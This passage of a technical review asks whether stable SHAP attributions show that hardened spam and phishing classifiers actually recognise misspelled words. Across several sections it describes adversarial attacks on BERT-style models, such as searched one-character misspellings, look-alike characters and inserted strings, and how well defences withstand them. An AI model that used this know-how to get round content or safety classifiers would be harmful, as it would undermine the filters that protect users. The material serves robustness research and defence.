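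These figures do not prove that adversarial training makes attributions less steady. The attack searches for harmful synonyms separately for each classifier, and it may have to change more words to fool an adversarially trained one. More changes would lower Kendall's tau even if each changed word affected the attributions no more than it did without adversarial training.

Adversarial training looks somewhat better in *DARE*, a study of medical texts by Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023). They searched for word substitutions that changed the attributions most while keeping the label. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the integrated gradients before and after the attack. The last column is for a method that trains directly on the attributions.

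| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of cancer research | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Patients' reviews of drugs | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |

Adversarial training helped a lot with the abstracts but barely helped with the other two collections. Across four attribution methods and three collections, it raised the similarity in 11 of 12 comparisons, though mostly by less than 0.1. It can evidently make attributions steadier, but a developer cannot assume that it has done so for a particular filter.

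### Training on the attributions themselves

FLAT had more consistent results. It produced steadier attributions than both ordinary and adversarial training in all 32 of Chen and Ji's comparisons using integrated gradients. With LIME, its attributions were also steadier than under ordinary training every time, but DeBERTa's Kendall's tau never rose by more than 0.03.

FLAT also made predictions more robust to attacks not used in training. Chen and Ji trained the four networks against TextFooler and tested them on short film reviews with six other attacks. FLAT had the highest accuracy in all 24 tests, although BERT trained with FLAT still scored below 16% against four of the six attacks. Matching the importance scores seems to have contributed to FLAT's robustness. When Chen and Ji set γ to zero for an older kind of network, accuracy under attack fell from 17.8% to 10.0%. This comparison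 used only one training run per setting.

The method in the last column of the medical table is called FAR, a framework for training robust attributions that Ivankay and colleagues adapted from image classifiers. For each training text, it searches for substitutions that raise a combination of the classification error and the distance between the clean and altered attributions. The network then learns to reduce

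(1 − λ) × classification error + λ × distance between the attributions

where λ sets the balance between the two. The training used integrated gradients, but other attributions became steadier too. For the drug reviews, the similarity for DeepLIFT rose from 0.25 with ordinary training to 0.77.

The evaluation favoured FAR, because Ivankay and colleagues used the same search to create its training examples and to test the trained network. They acknowledge that a stronger attack could still change the attributions. FAR also needs a lot of memory, because training must backpropagate through the attribution calculation as well as the network's output.

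A more basic problem with using such training as evidence for the SHAP argument is that, once a developer has trained for steady attributions, finding them shows mainly that the training worked. Suppose a developer uses FAR to make a phishing filter's attributions steady when "account" becomes "acc0unt". The filter's attributions could become steady either because it learned to recognise the misspelled word or because it relies on "your", which the attack doesn't change.

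Neither method has a direct equivalent for misspellings. FLAT compares each replaced word with one replacement at the same position, but "acc0unt" splits into several tokens. A developer would first have to decide how to combine the importance scores of those tokens. Many other misspelled words also start with "acc", so a single score for that fragment could not be right for all of them.

### Models that select their words first

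It is easier to see which words a model uses if it selects part of a text and predicts from that part alone. The other words can affect the label only by influencing the selector, the network that chooses the part. If an attack changes the selection, the model has changed the evidence it uses. The change can't be an error of a separate attribution method, because there isn't one.

In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) attacked five models of this kind. Their program searched for strings of words that would change the selection when inserted into any text from a collection, but leave most labels the same. It inserted five strings of five tokens each. In one beer review, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" left the label correct but made the selection plainly wrong. For one model, the selection shifted towards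 punctuation or other meaningless tokens in 57% of the affected beer reviews.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training makes the selection steadier, using one model design on film reviews and a reading comprehension task. It made no significant difference, and in one case the attack changed the selection more after training than before. This agrees with the mixed results for attributions, and it is harder to blame on the attribution method.

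However, the training covered a different attack from the one in the test. The training examples came from earlier work that replaced nouns, numbers and names in the less relevant parts of a text, while the test inserted new strings chosen with full access to the network. Adversarial training might do better against the kind of attack it covers.

Training on human rationales did not protect the models' selection of words either. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacked models dropped words that annotators had marked and selected meaningless ones. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen and colleagues had found a similar problem with inserted sentences. On the reading comprehension task, training on rationales raised the F1 score for agreement with the annotators from 15.8 to 36.1 on clean text. But the trained model also selected 58.7% of the attack sentences, up from 35.8%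 without that training. It had become better at selecting text that looked relevant, and the attack sentences were written to look relevant.

Models trained on rationales lost more accuracy under attack than models trained without them, partly because they started higher. On the reading comprehension task, rationales raised accuracy on clean text from 65.4% to 68.7%, but under attack the two models had nearly the same accuracy, 63.7% with rationales and 63.6% without.

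A different kind of supervision did help. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the model for selecting them. On a fact-checking task, the model trained on rationales had selected the right evidence and left out the attack sentence in only 11.3% of cases. Adding the random sentences to training raised this to 63.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 81.4% to 86.1%. Both improved because the training taught the selector what to ignore. However, it is easier to teach a model to ignore an inserted sentence than to recognise a misspelled word, because the model still needs the misspelled word's meaning.

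### A guarantee for classifiers that vote

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove what an attack must do to the attributions of one family of classifiers. Such a classifier makes many copies of a text and masks a random selection of the words in each, 80% by default. It then runs an ordinary classifier on every copy and takes a majority vote. A word's attribution for a label is the label's share of the votes among copies that show the word, divided by the number of words in the text. These attributions add up to the label's share of all the votes, and they rank the words in the same order as Shapley values for the vote.

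For example, suppose a phishing email has 30 words and each copy shows six of them. The classifier labels 90% of the clean email's copies "phishing" and 10% "legitimate". To change the majority label, an attacker must change the labels of at least 40% of the copies, and only copies that show an altered word can change. One altered word appears in 20% of the copies and at least one of two appears in about 37%, so misspelling one or two words cannot change the majority label. With three altered words, the share is about 50%, which could be enough.

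If the attacker succeeds with three words, the switched copies raise those words' attributions for "legitimate". Each copy contributes one sixth of its vote to the attribution of each word it shows, so the three words together must gain at least 0.40/6, or 0.067. That is an average of 0.022 per word, compared with about 0.017 across all the words when the vote is tied, so the altered words will tend to rank high. Wang and Jia use this reasoning to derive a minimum number of altered words that must appear among the top-ranked words whenever an attack changes the label. The minimum can be zero if the attacker alters many words or the original vote was close.

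The guarantee covers misspellings because it allows any change to a limited number of words, provided the word count stays the same. But it helps an analyst find the words behind a successful attack, whereas the SHAP check concerns attacks that fail to change the label. The guarantee does not cover how steady the attributions are in those cases.

One step in the proof limits how far the attributions of unaltered words can shift, whether or not the label changes. In the example with one misspelled word, only 5/29 of the copies that show a given unaltered word also show the misspelled one, so the unaltered word's attribution can move by at most 17% of its maximum. The misspelled word's attribution matters most in the SHAP check, but it has no similar limit, because every copy that shows that word could change its vote.

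Voting also makes each prediction take much more computation. Wang and Jia use 1,000 copies per text by default and 10,000 to calculate the guarantee. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence because the copies are a random sample. The attributions add only about 0.03 seconds, since they reuse the votes. Running SHAP on the same classifier with 1,000 evaluations would take a million runs of the underlying network.

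A phishing filter like Sajad U P's, which reads the whole email once, has no such guarantee. The guarantee also does not show that a voting classifier recognises misspelled words, because any given word is hidden in most of the copies it votes on.

### The evidence for each kind of training

The table sets out which kinds of training have made attributions or word selections steadier in experiments.

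| Training | Changes tested | Effect on attributions or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy text alone | none | unknown |
| Noisy text and shifted embeddings | misspellings and deletions in one email | no clear gain with SHAP or LIME, some with integrated gradients |
| Adversarial training on altered words | word substitutions, inserted strings | sometimes steadier, sometimes less steady |
| Human rationales | inserted strings and sentences | no protection |
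| Penalty for selecting irrelevant sentences | inserted sentences | better selection under attack |
| Matched importance scores (FLAT) | synonyms | steadier, though only slightly for DeBERTa with LIME |
| Training on attributions (FAR) | word substitutions | much steadier for some methods, against the attack used in training |

The clearest gains come from training that acts directly on the attributions, the importance scores or the selection, but none of those experiments used misspellings or SHAP. The largest gap is the lack of attribution results for training on noisy text, which produced almost all of the phishing filter's robustness. To fill it, a developer could train several copies of each of the four phishing filters with different random seeds, misspell only "account" in a few hundred emails, and compare the whole-word SHAP values of "account" and its misspelling. This would show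 whether training on noisy text helps the misspelled word keep the SHAP value of the correct spelling.

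## Other causes of robustness and the tests that tell them apart

SHAP computes its values from the filter's scores and has no effect on them, so the argument's fourth premise, that stable SHAP values explain stable predictions, cannot be literally true. Stable values can at most be a sign of whatever keeps the label unchanged. The argument assumes that the filter still treats "acc0unt" as "account", but at least five other causes could keep the label unchanged, and most of them would keep the SHAP values stable too.

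### A weak attack

The attack may have missed misspellings that would have worked. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT to detect spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then altered a small set of spam messages, first inserting look-alike characters, then adding spaces, and finally appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The model reclassified none of them as legitimate, and most kept a high spam score throughout.

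Hummel and colleagues chose these edits in advance and did not search for harmful ones. One example changes "network customer" to "netw0rk cust0mer" but leaves "WINNER!!" and "claim code" intact. Another changes "URGENT" to "URG3NT" but leaves "won" and "FREE" intact. If the filter relies on the intact words, the SHAP values of those words will probably stay high, and a developer could mistake that for robustness. Hummel and colleagues describe the experiment as a limited sensitivity test and do not conclude that spam filters resist attack in general.

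An attack that searches for damaging edits can give a very different result. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tried permitted one-character edits of a film review until one flipped BERT's label. The edits could swap, drop, insert or mistype letters inside a word, but not change its first or last letter. One edit per review cut accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. People who read a sample of 50 reviews that BERT now got wrong found that 48 still expressed the original opinion.

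The number of misspellings the attacker can try also matters. An attacker can swap neighbouring inner letters of "account" in at most four ways, but can insert a letter in 156 ways. BERT's accuracy was 64.1% when the attack could only swap letters and 46.2% when it could only insert them. A developer should therefore report how many misspellings the attack tried for each text, as well as how often it succeeded.

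### Repair before classification

Some systems correct the spelling of the text before it reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues put a small network in front of BERT to predict the correct form of each word. The network receives the word's first letter, its last letter and the letters between them in no particular order, so "acocunt" and "account" give it the same input. When the network doesn't recognize a word, the system can leave the word unchanged, use a second network with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

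| Defence | Words the repair gets wrong | BERT's accuracy, one searched edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | no repair | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training | no repair | 47.0% |
| Repair, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 68.0% |
| Repair, second network | 6.9% | 73.0% |
| Repair, neutral word | 10.6% | 75.0% |

The neutral word gave the best protection even though the second network repaired more words correctly. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. When an unknown word always becomes "a", trying another misspelling of it does not help the attacker. In those cases BERT never receives the attacked word, so recognising that word cannot be why BERT kept its label. The substitution also removes correctly spelled names that are outside the repair network's vocabulary. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered BERT's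 accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%.

Repair can also follow fixed rules. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their rules turn Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters, rejoin spaced-out words, shorten runs of repeated characters and change digits back to letters. They attacked 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's yes-or-no predictions changed.

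| Attack | Used in training | Changed without repair | Changed with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | yes | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | yes | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Accents removed | yes | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Spaces added | no | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Characters repeated | no | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy combination | no | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| **Average** | | **8.7%** | **3.0%** |

The rules do not restore accents, so repair makes no difference in that row. With look-alike letters, no prediction changed after repair. If the rules restore a text exactly, the classifier receives the same input as before the attack, and SHAP values for the whole system cannot change. The check then gives a perfect result without testing how the classifier handles misspellings. Switching off the repair shows how much it contributed. Górski and colleagues also warn that their rules undo alterations they themselves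 made, so the figures do not cover an attacker who adapts to the rules.

### Enough evidence in the other words

A filter may also give an attacked text the same label as before because the rest of the text contains enough evidence. In *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao and Mao (2022) trained BERT to produce two sets of features. One set predicts the label, and only this set decides the classifier's prediction. The other predicts whether someone has attacked the text. They used another network to minimize the information the two sets share. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, this method raised accuracy on short film reviews from 17.7% to 40.8%, while accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

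Zhao and Mao then compared attributions on three sentences. When ordinary BERT classified "the most hopelessly monotonous film of the year", most of the attribution went to "hopeless", and the label changed to favourable when an attack replaced the phrase with "lethally fanfare". In the hardened model, most of the tokens contributed, and the label did not change. But the researchers picked sentences on which their model had succeeded and BERT had failed, so the comparison cannot show how often a model is robust because it uses evidence in other words. The attack also replaced words instead of misspelling them, and the attributions came from a method other than SHAP.

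Classifiers that vote provide stronger evidence. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, made many copies of each email, deleted a random 90% of the words from each copy, and took a vote over the predictions of a RoBERTa model trained on such fragments. On a spam collection averaging 228 words per email, the vote was 97.81% accurate, compared with 98.02% for RoBERTa on whole emails. Any one word appears in only about a tenth of the copies, so most of the votes on an email do not depend on it.

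The vote also has a guarantee that works much like Wang and Jia's. Altering six words can affect only the copies that contain at least one of them, which is about 47% of the copies (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47), so a label with 97% of the votes keeps its majority. For at least half of the test emails, the guarantee covered six altered words with 95% confidence. These predictions would therefore stay the same even if the classifier recognised none of the attacked words.

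SHAP can sometimes show that a label survived the attack because other words supported it, since the unrecognised word loses its SHAP value even though the label stays the same. But when fifty words contribute to the prediction, each has a small value, and the loss of one may be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Misspellings learned in training

Hardening may teach a filter the misspellings in its training data but little about misspelled words in general. Sajad U P trained and tested the phishing filter on the same kinds of random noise, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it learned anything more general.

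*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) separates these causes by leaving some attacks out of training. It compares a BERT model trained on spam messages with inserted characters to one trained on the full range of attacks. The narrowly trained model was at most 2.3 percentage points behind on five related attacks, but it was 4.0 points behind when the attack reordered the text and 19.8 points behind on look-alike characters.

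Zhao and Mao's model, which spread its evidence over most tokens, shows a similar limit. They used DeepWordBug to generate training examples, and their method gained 23.1 points against that attack on the short film reviews. It gained 1.8 points against TextBugger, which also changes characters but was not used in training. Much of the robustness therefore seems specific to the attacks used in training, which the three attribution examples would not have revealed. The Polish classifier also changed fewer predictions under the three attacks used in its training, though those attacks may just have been milder.

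Misspellings of new words can be as hard for a classifier as new kinds of misspelling. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered BERT's training error but barely helped on test reviews, where the attack changed words it had not changed in training. A filter trained on hundreds of examples of "acc0unt" may have learned it as a separate word that means the same as "account", and may still fail on "passw0rd".

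Tokenization helps to explain these failures. According to *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), a deleted letter that breaks up a token often moves a sentence's embeddings far from anything seen in training, whereas a change of capital letters usually leaves the token whole and the embeddings close by. The study trains on damaging misspellings, which it finds by considering every one-character variant *z* of a sentence *x* and choosing the one with the largest value of

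*g* · (*E*(*z*) − *E*(*x*))

Here *E* gives the embeddings, and *g* is the gradient of the classifier's error at the clean sentence. The product estimates how much each variant would raise the error, and the same gradient works for every variant. A developer could use the same calculation to find misspellings for a test.

If a filter has learned "acc0unt" as a separate word, SHAP will give that spelling about the same value as "account". The comparison therefore can't distinguish this filter from one that handles misspellings that were not in its training data.

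### Odd spelling as evidence of phishing

Ahmed and Pourmoafi's figures suggest that a filter can also seem robust because it labels most altered emails as phishing. On their 275 altered emails, DistilBERT still caught 90.80% of the phishing, compared with 98.78% on ordinary test mail, but it recognised just 24.11% of the legitimate emails, down from 99.32%. It would have seemed fairly robust if only phishing emails had been attacked. The simpler word-frequency filter showed the same pattern, catching 87.12% of the altered phishing emails and recognising 30.36% of the altered legitimate ones.

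The two filters' top-ranked features did not overlap. The simpler filter's were visible cues such as "click", "account", "http" and "thanks", while DistilBERT's credit was spread over names and words that depend on context. Ahmed and Pourmoafi infer that the attacks weakened both kinds of evidence at once. The figures also fit the hypothesis that both filters treated the damage itself as a sign of phishing. The filters shared 75 errors. They would have shared about 61 if their errors had been independent within each class, so most of the overlap arises because both flagged most of the legitimate mail.

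The study cannot confirm this hypothesis because the researchers did not score the unaltered originals. These came from an unfamiliar collection, so the filters may have flagged the legitimate ones even without the spelling changes.

One message in the spam experiment by Hummel and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. The filter had missed it, giving it a spam score near 0. Look-alike characters raised the score to nearly 1, and normalising them brought it back to nearly 0, so the odd characters themselves evidently caused the increase. However, the researchers did not put such characters into legitimate messages, so we don't know whether the filter would have flagged those too.

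A network has the information it would need to react this way. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted the prompts of five general language models by shuffling letters inside words, among other changes. They trained a simple classifier to tell corrupted prompts from clean ones using only the models' internal activations, the numbers each layer passes on. From the earliest layers, the classifier ranked a corrupted prompt above a clean one 96% to 100% of the time. This does not show that the models used the information in their answers.

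### Recovery of the word inside the network

The SHAP argument holds only if the network works out the intended word and uses it. Most of the evidence that networks can do this comes from general language models, which are much larger than a typical phishing filter.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues split correctly spelled questions into single characters and gave them to three language models. Gemma 2 9B lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on an easy science test. For each position, the researchers compared its activations with the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. In the best layer, 96.8% of the question's original tokens appeared among these matches, so the model had assembled the characters into words.

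They also tested whether the model used those words by removing the part of the activations that corresponded to each word. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in an early layer but changed little when it started in a later one, presumably because the model had already used the words. Recovery is only part of the explanation, though. On the same test, Qwen 2.5 7B recovered fewer tokens than Llama 3.2 3B (53.8% compared with 69.9%) but lost far fewer points (2.3 compared with 35.8). The task was also easier than reading "acc0unt", because every letter was present and correct.

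*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* used real typos in a task where models name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". It looked for "typo neurons", which are more active when a definition contains a typo than when it is clean or has no typo but is split into the same number of tokens. It then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that best fit this description and, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random.

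| Model | Clean text, random neurons off | Clean text, typo neurons off | Typos, random neurons off | Typos, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, but it did about as much harm on clean text as on text with typos, so these neurons seem to matter for processing text in general. The researchers acknowledge this and add that their method cannot distinguish neurons that correct typos from neurons that typos disturb. Their evidence for specialised attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, is weaker still. In the 27B model, accuracy on text with typos was 67% with the "typo heads" switched off and 33% with the same number of random heads switched off.

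A network might also recover a word without using all its letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) took words that become indistinguishable when their inner letters are shuffled, such as "form" and "from", and hid them in otherwise clean sentences. BERT scored the correct word above the other candidates in 96.58% of about 2.55 million sentences. There were usually only two candidates, so guessing would have been right about half the time, but the result still shows that context can identify the word when a few familiar letters fit more than one.

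### Changing one word at a time

A developer can test many of these explanations by changing a single word and reading the new score, without computing any attributions. One such test hides only the misspelled word and compares three scores:

retained share = (misspelled score − masked score) ÷ (clean score − masked score)

In the example "verify your acc0unt", the clean score is 0.95, the misspelled score is 0.85 and the score with the word masked is 0.40. The retained share is (0.85 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 82%, in probability and 64% in log-odds. A share near zero means the misspelling contributes no more than the mask. If the clean and masked scores are almost equal, the share is meaningless, but their closeness shows that the other words were enough. Since a filter may respond oddly to mask tokens, the developer should repeat the test with a neutral word in place of the mask. If the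 filter can infer the hidden word from context, both tests will understate how much the word matters.

A high retained share may come from the odd spelling rather than the word. Misspelling a neutral word can show which is responsible. If "tom0rrow" raises the phishing score of both phishing and legitimate emails, the filter treats odd spelling as evidence of phishing.

Studies should also report accuracy for each class separately, because a filter that flags every email scores well on a test set made up mostly of phishing. Averaging the two classes' accuracies corrects for this. DistilBERT averages 57.5% on the altered emails, compared with 50% for a filter that flags everything.

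The developer can test whether the filter reads the misspelled word by replacing the intended word with its opposite and misspelling that too. This replacement is called a counterfactual edit because it should change the correct label. The made-up scores below are the probability that a short film review is favourable.

| Classifier | brilliant | dreadful | brill1ant | dreadfu1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
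| Recovers the word | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Gets nothing from the misspelled word | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Treats odd spelling as unfavourable | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the classifier that recovers the word scores the two misspellings differently. Few phishing words have exact opposites, but a developer could change "your account has been suspended" to "your account has been renewed". The test works only if the replacement noticeably changes the score when spelled correctly.

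A classifier that had learned "brill1ant" and "dreadfu1" in training would also pass the test. The developer should therefore repeat it with a kind of misspelling that never appeared in training, and with words that were never misspelled in the training data.

### Copying activations from the clean text

A developer can use activation patching to look for the recovered word inside the network. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) notes that this method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. The developer runs the clean text, saves the activations at every layer, and then runs the attacked text. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces the misspelled word's activations with the saved ones, lets the later layers run, and reads the score. The paper measures results in raw scores instead of probabilities because raw scores change more smoothly.

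Garg and Beck used this method on their five language models. In early layers, copying clean activations had the largest effect at the corrupted words. In later layers, the effect was larger at the other words, and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. They interpret this as repair that begins at the corrupted words and spreads. But information from any word a model uses must reach the output position, so the same pattern could appear without repair.

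Activation patching usually measures how much of a lost score the clean activations restore, but a robust filter has little to restore. The developer can learn more by patching in activations from the clean word and, separately, from its opposite. If the filter has recovered "brilliant" from "brill1ant" by a given layer, activations from "brilliant" should barely change the score, while those from "dreadful" should change it a lot. If neither patch has much effect at any layer, the filter is not using the word.

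Copying activations requires the clean and misspelled texts to have matching token positions, so Garg and Beck could use this method only for corruptions that kept the texts aligned. "Account" is one token, but "acc0unt" is several. A developer can work around this by splitting the clean word into the same number of pieces, as the typo-neuron study did with "young". The developer should first check that the filter gives the split word about the same score as the whole word. Otherwise, the copied activations will themselves come from a damaged input.

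*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats two warnings from earlier work. Results can vary with the choice of texts, the kind of corruption, the number of activations copied and the measure of the output. A positive result shows that the activations contribute to the prediction in that set-up, but it does not fully explain how the network reached the prediction.

### What each explanation predicts

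The table assumes that an attack misspelled one intended word in a phishing email, that the classifier's label did not change, and that only one cause was responsible. "Varies" means that the cause does not clearly predict the result.

| Test | Weak attack | Repair | Other words | Learned misspellings | Odd spelling | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of the misspelled word | steady | steady | falls | steady | steady or higher | steady |
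| Searched attack: does the label hold? | no | if the rules cover it | yes | for trained kinds | yes | mostly |
| Repair switched off: does the label hold? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misspelled word masked: does the score fall? | varies | yes | barely | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral word misspelled: does the score rise? | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Unseen kind of misspelling: does the label hold? | varies | if the rules cover it | yes | no | yes | mostly |
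| Classes reported separately: does legitimate mail do worse? | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Opposite word misspelled: does the score follow it? | varies | yes | barely | for trained kinds | no | yes |
| Activations copied: which copy changes the score? | varies | opposite only | neither | opposite only | both | opposite only |

The misspelled word keeps its SHAP value under recovery, a weak attack, repair, learned misspellings and odd spelling, so SHAP alone cannot distinguish recovery from the other four. SHAP can show that the other words were enough for the prediction, but only if the developer checks the misspelled word's own value.

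No other single test can tell all the causes apart either. Learned misspellings and recovery give the same results when the developer masks the word or copies activations, and differ only when the misspelling or the word is new. Repair differs from recovery mainly when the developer switches repair off. Reliance on odd spelling is easier to detect because it should give different results for the neutral word, legitimate mail and the misspelled opposite.

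Most of these tests require few runs of the filter. For one email, a developer scores six versions: the clean text, the misspelled text, the text with the word masked, the text with a neutral word misspelled, the text with the opposite word spelled correctly, and the text with the opposite word misspelled. SHAP's default limit is 500 runs for each text.

A real filter may be robust for several reasons at once. It might preserve half of the effect of "account" when the word is spelled "acc0unt", treat the zero itself as slight evidence for the label, and have enough evidence elsewhere in the email to keep the label without either. The sizes of the changes then matter more than the yes-or-no answers in the table, and a developer should report them over a few hundred emails, with separate figures for each kind of misspelling.
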